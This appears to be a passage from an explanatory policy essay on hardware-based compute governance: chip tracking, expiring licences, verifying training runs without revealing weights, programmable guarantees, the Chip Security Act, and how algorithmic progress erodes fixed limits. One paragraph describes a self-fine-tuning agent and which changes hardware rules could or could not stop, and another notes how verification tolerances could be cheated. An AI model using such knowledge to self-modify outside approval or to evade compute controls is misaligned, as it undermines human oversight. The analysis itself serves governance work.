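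Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software signs readings such as a chip's power use, temperature and network delay with a certificate that the company builds into each chip, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* notes that the software can't switch a chip off and that customers could originally decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, about as many as one large data centre holds.

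A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimated that Chinese companies get two-fifths of their AI computing power by renting chips in other countries through the cloud. If one of those chips were in Malaysia, a location check would correctly report that it was there, but wouldn't identify the company renting it.

### Licences that expire

Under a scheme usually called "offline licensing", a licence allows a chip a fixed number of operations, after which the chip stops or slows down sharply. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, the chip would count its operations, its owner would apply for more before the allowance ran out, and a central authority would sign a new licence if it approved. The licensing is "offline" because the owner can deliver the licence as a file without connecting the chip to the internet.

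A chip does about 10²¹ operations a month at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the rate used earlier for a large data centre. A chip licensed for a tenth of that each month would stop after three days. But counting operations doesn't distinguish training from other work. With full licences, 100,000 chips could spend a month serving customers or doing a single training run of 10²⁶ operations.

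RAND researchers have also proposed the "fixed set", which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarises. Chips in a fixed set can't join a large cluster, because the hardware restricts their network connections. A set of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Developers would probably try to train across many sets over slower connections, which wastes computing power, but perhaps not enough to stop them.

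Manufacturers might be able to add licences to existing chips through firmware. Scher and Thiergart think this is very unlikely to be secure against a state, though cameras that reveal tampering could help.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁵ operations. A wants to show that it has kept to the limit without handing over its model. With signed records, the check could work like this:

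1. A gives B the public keys of all the chips in its declared data centres, and inspectors count the chips.
2. A trains a model on 20,000 chips for ten days. Every few minutes, each chip records how many operations it has done, which chips it exchanged data with and a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. It then signs the record. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any weight changes, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
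3. B checks the signatures and adds up the operations: 20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 864,000 seconds is about 6.9 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit.
4. B checks that no chip has gaps in its records, and that the first fingerprint matches weights from an agreed random procedure. Otherwise A could split one long run into two shorter ones.
5. B picks 30 of the run's 1,000 segments at random. A repeats them on a sealed computer that both countries have inspected, and the computer reports only whether the results match the records.

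If A had falsified 10% of the segments, the chance that all 30 checks would miss them would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Repeating 30 segments takes only 3% of the original computation. B learns how large the run was and when it happened, but not the weights, the data or the training method. The example broadly follows a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023.

Two runs of the same computation on AI chips often differ slightly because of rounding, and even the smallest difference changes the fingerprint completely. The sealed computer would therefore have to compare the weights themselves rather than their fingerprints, and tolerate small differences. Someone could cheat by hiding small changes within that tolerance.

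Once chips can produce records of large training runs, the companies that signed the Paris Declaration could voluntarily exchange those records without a treaty between countries. But nobody could make a company declare all its chips.

### Rules that the parties can load

Licences and meters each have a single function, and replacing a chip design takes years. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would instead be programmable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes two main parts. A "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip monitors the chip's work and applies the rules the parties have loaded, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules could limit the size of training runs or let a developer prove that it had tested a model without showing the model to anyone.

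Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe versions of these guarantees that manufacturers could build into new chips, retrofit to existing ones or add through firmware. In one design, the guarantee processor controls the data that enters and leaves the AI chip, so it can block forbidden work. This would be much like the small veto program described earlier, with a copy next to every chip.

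This could help with the agent that fine-tunes itself every night. The parties could load a rule that lets chips serve only models whose fingerprints are on an approved list. The agent could still train a new version of itself, but couldn't use it until someone had tested and approved it. The rule wouldn't stop the agent from rewriting its notes or tools, because those changes don't alter the weights.

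Reliable cost figures for any of this are scarce. If the extra parts added 1% to the price of a $30,000 chip, a data centre of 100,000 chips would cost $30 million more, a small addition to the $3 billion for the chips. The delay while engineers make the design secure might be a bigger problem than the added expense.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been working on a much simpler requirement, meant to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, first planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. But the Chip Security Act, which he and other lawmakers introduced in May 2025, focused on tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that the draft excluded consumer hardware and didn't require an off-switch.

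The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later supports Foster's account.

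The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism", but periodic audits at the customer's site would count as one. Rehman objects that an owner could move smuggled chips before an audit unless the audit was random or came at very short notice. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to.

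In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had yet to vote on the final package. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

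The Chip Security Act would do little about recursive self-improvement, because it covers only exported chips and only their location. A company in California could use AI to train successive AI systems without triggering it. The Act could still provide a starting point for a later agreement. Rehman points out that it would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

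### How a compute limit loosens

Better security can't stop a limit on operations from loosening as algorithms improve. If a capability needs *C* operations today and algorithms improve *g*-fold each year, the capability will need *C*/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed halves every eight months, which corresponds to a *g* of about 2.8.

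The table starts from a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today and shows how many of today's chips could produce it in a month.

| Time from now | Operations at 3-fold a year | Chips | Operations at 6-fold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 32,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 |
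| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 450 |

A limit of 10²⁵ operations would rule out this capability at first. After about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 at the faster one, a developer could reach it within the limit. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, the rate will rise. If it doubled each year, from 3-fold to 6-fold to 12-fold, the total improvement after three years would be 216-fold, the same as for a constant 6-fold rate, and the fourth year would multiply that by 24. These figures leave out gains from better scaffolds.

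A fixed limit can still slow development considerably. Developers have roughly quadrupled the computation in their largest training runs each year. If algorithms also become 3 times as efficient each year, effective computation grows 12-fold annually, or 1,728-fold over three years. Under a fixed limit, only the algorithms would improve, and the three-year gain would be 27-fold. So a limit could delay a particular capability, but it wouldn't prevent developers from eventually reaching it.

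### The price of a falling limit

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve, but this would affect more and more people. A limit of 10²⁶ operations concerns a few companies with enormous data centres. After three years of improvement at the faster rate, the equivalent limit would apply to anyone able to run 450 chips for a month, including many universities and medium-sized companies. They might have to apply for licences or submit records for research on medicines or weather, even if they had no interest in building a frontier model.

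The limit would eventually fall to what a home computer can do. A good gaming card can do very roughly 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the limit started at 10²⁶, it would reach that level in a little over nine years at the slower rate and just under six at the faster one. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers or accept that the capability had spread. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists among the design's limitations that FlexHEGs could govern only the frontier.

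Exemptions would reduce the burden. A programmable chip could allow a weather simulation of any size and restrict only work that looks like AI training, though a developer could try to disguise training as a simulation. Governments could also use the delay to prepare defences against a capability before it became cheap, instead of trying to restrict it forever.

A limit that falls over time also affects the choice of hardware. Fixing the limit in the circuit protects it best, but then nobody can lower it. A limit that the parties can change by signed update is easier to keep current, but also easier for an attacker to raise.

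### Old, altered and foreign chips

Millions of AI chips already in use lack these functions, and their owners have little reason to add them. An agreement would have to cover these chips from the start, through a register and inspections, because better algorithms would make them more useful even if, as is usually argued, new chips soon outnumber them. If the world's total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, the old chips would account for only an eighth of the total after three years. But if algorithms improved 3-fold a year, those old chips could then do as much as 27 times their number could today.

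Tampering is a more serious problem when the owner is a state, because a government can take a chip into a laboratory, open it and try to read its private key for as long as it likes. Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", and thought that progress would be hard. If each chip has its own key, a stolen key exposes only one chip. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would make it harder to open thousands of chips unnoticed. But these measures need people on site, so on-chip mechanisms would supplement inspections, not replace them.

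A country could also make its own chips and leave the mechanism out. China is already building its own chip industry, led by Huawei. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would first have to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters, mostly by non-technical means and satellite images. Finding the factories seems feasible because they are few, expensive and hard to hide. Controlling what a factory produces would still require the host government's consent, so a US scheme imposed through exports couldn't cover Chinese chips.

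### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs the licences can shut down other people's computers. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that the H20 chips it sold to China could be located and turned off remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. A mechanism that both countries had agreed on and could inspect wouldn't be secret, but attackers would still be tempted to target it. Anyone who stole the licence-signing key could run chips without limit, and anyone who disrupted renewals could stop every licensed chip in the world, including those in hospitals and banks.

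Baker and colleagues suggest a milder form of licensing, in which the other party can see how chips are used but can't veto their use. That would remove the power to shut down a rival's data centres, but also the power to stop a breach. Another option is a shared key. If a rule change needed signatures from both countries, neither could secretly loosen the limit or tighten it for the other. But if every licence needed both signatures, either country could stop the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. To avoid this, the chips could continue under the old rules when the parties disagree, but the limit would then keep loosening until they agreed.

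### Agreeing to install it

Critics can reasonably object that only states that don't need such a mechanism would put it in their chips. This is right about a country that wants to race whatever others do, but less convincing for countries that would hold back if they could be sure of each other. In the repeated game described earlier, faster detection made restraint easier to sustain, and monthly signed records could speed up detection.

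Governments wouldn't all have to permit the mechanism at the same time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers uses ranging from unilateral steps to a comprehensive agreement, and discusses what countries would need to trust the hardware. A company with enough market power can also require a mechanism before any law does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region already had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. But Nvidia extended the requirement while Congress was preparing to legislate, so this is weak evidence that companies would act without the threat of law.

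Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a country's promise difficult or impossible to break later. Chips could come closer to providing one than software could. A state might remove a rule from its agents in a day, but if its chips worked only under the agreed rules and their enclosures resisted tampering, it would have to replace the chips, which could take years. Governments would find it reassuring for a rival's chips to have these limits, but the same limits on their own chips would alarm them, especially since nobody yet knows whether the enclosures would work.
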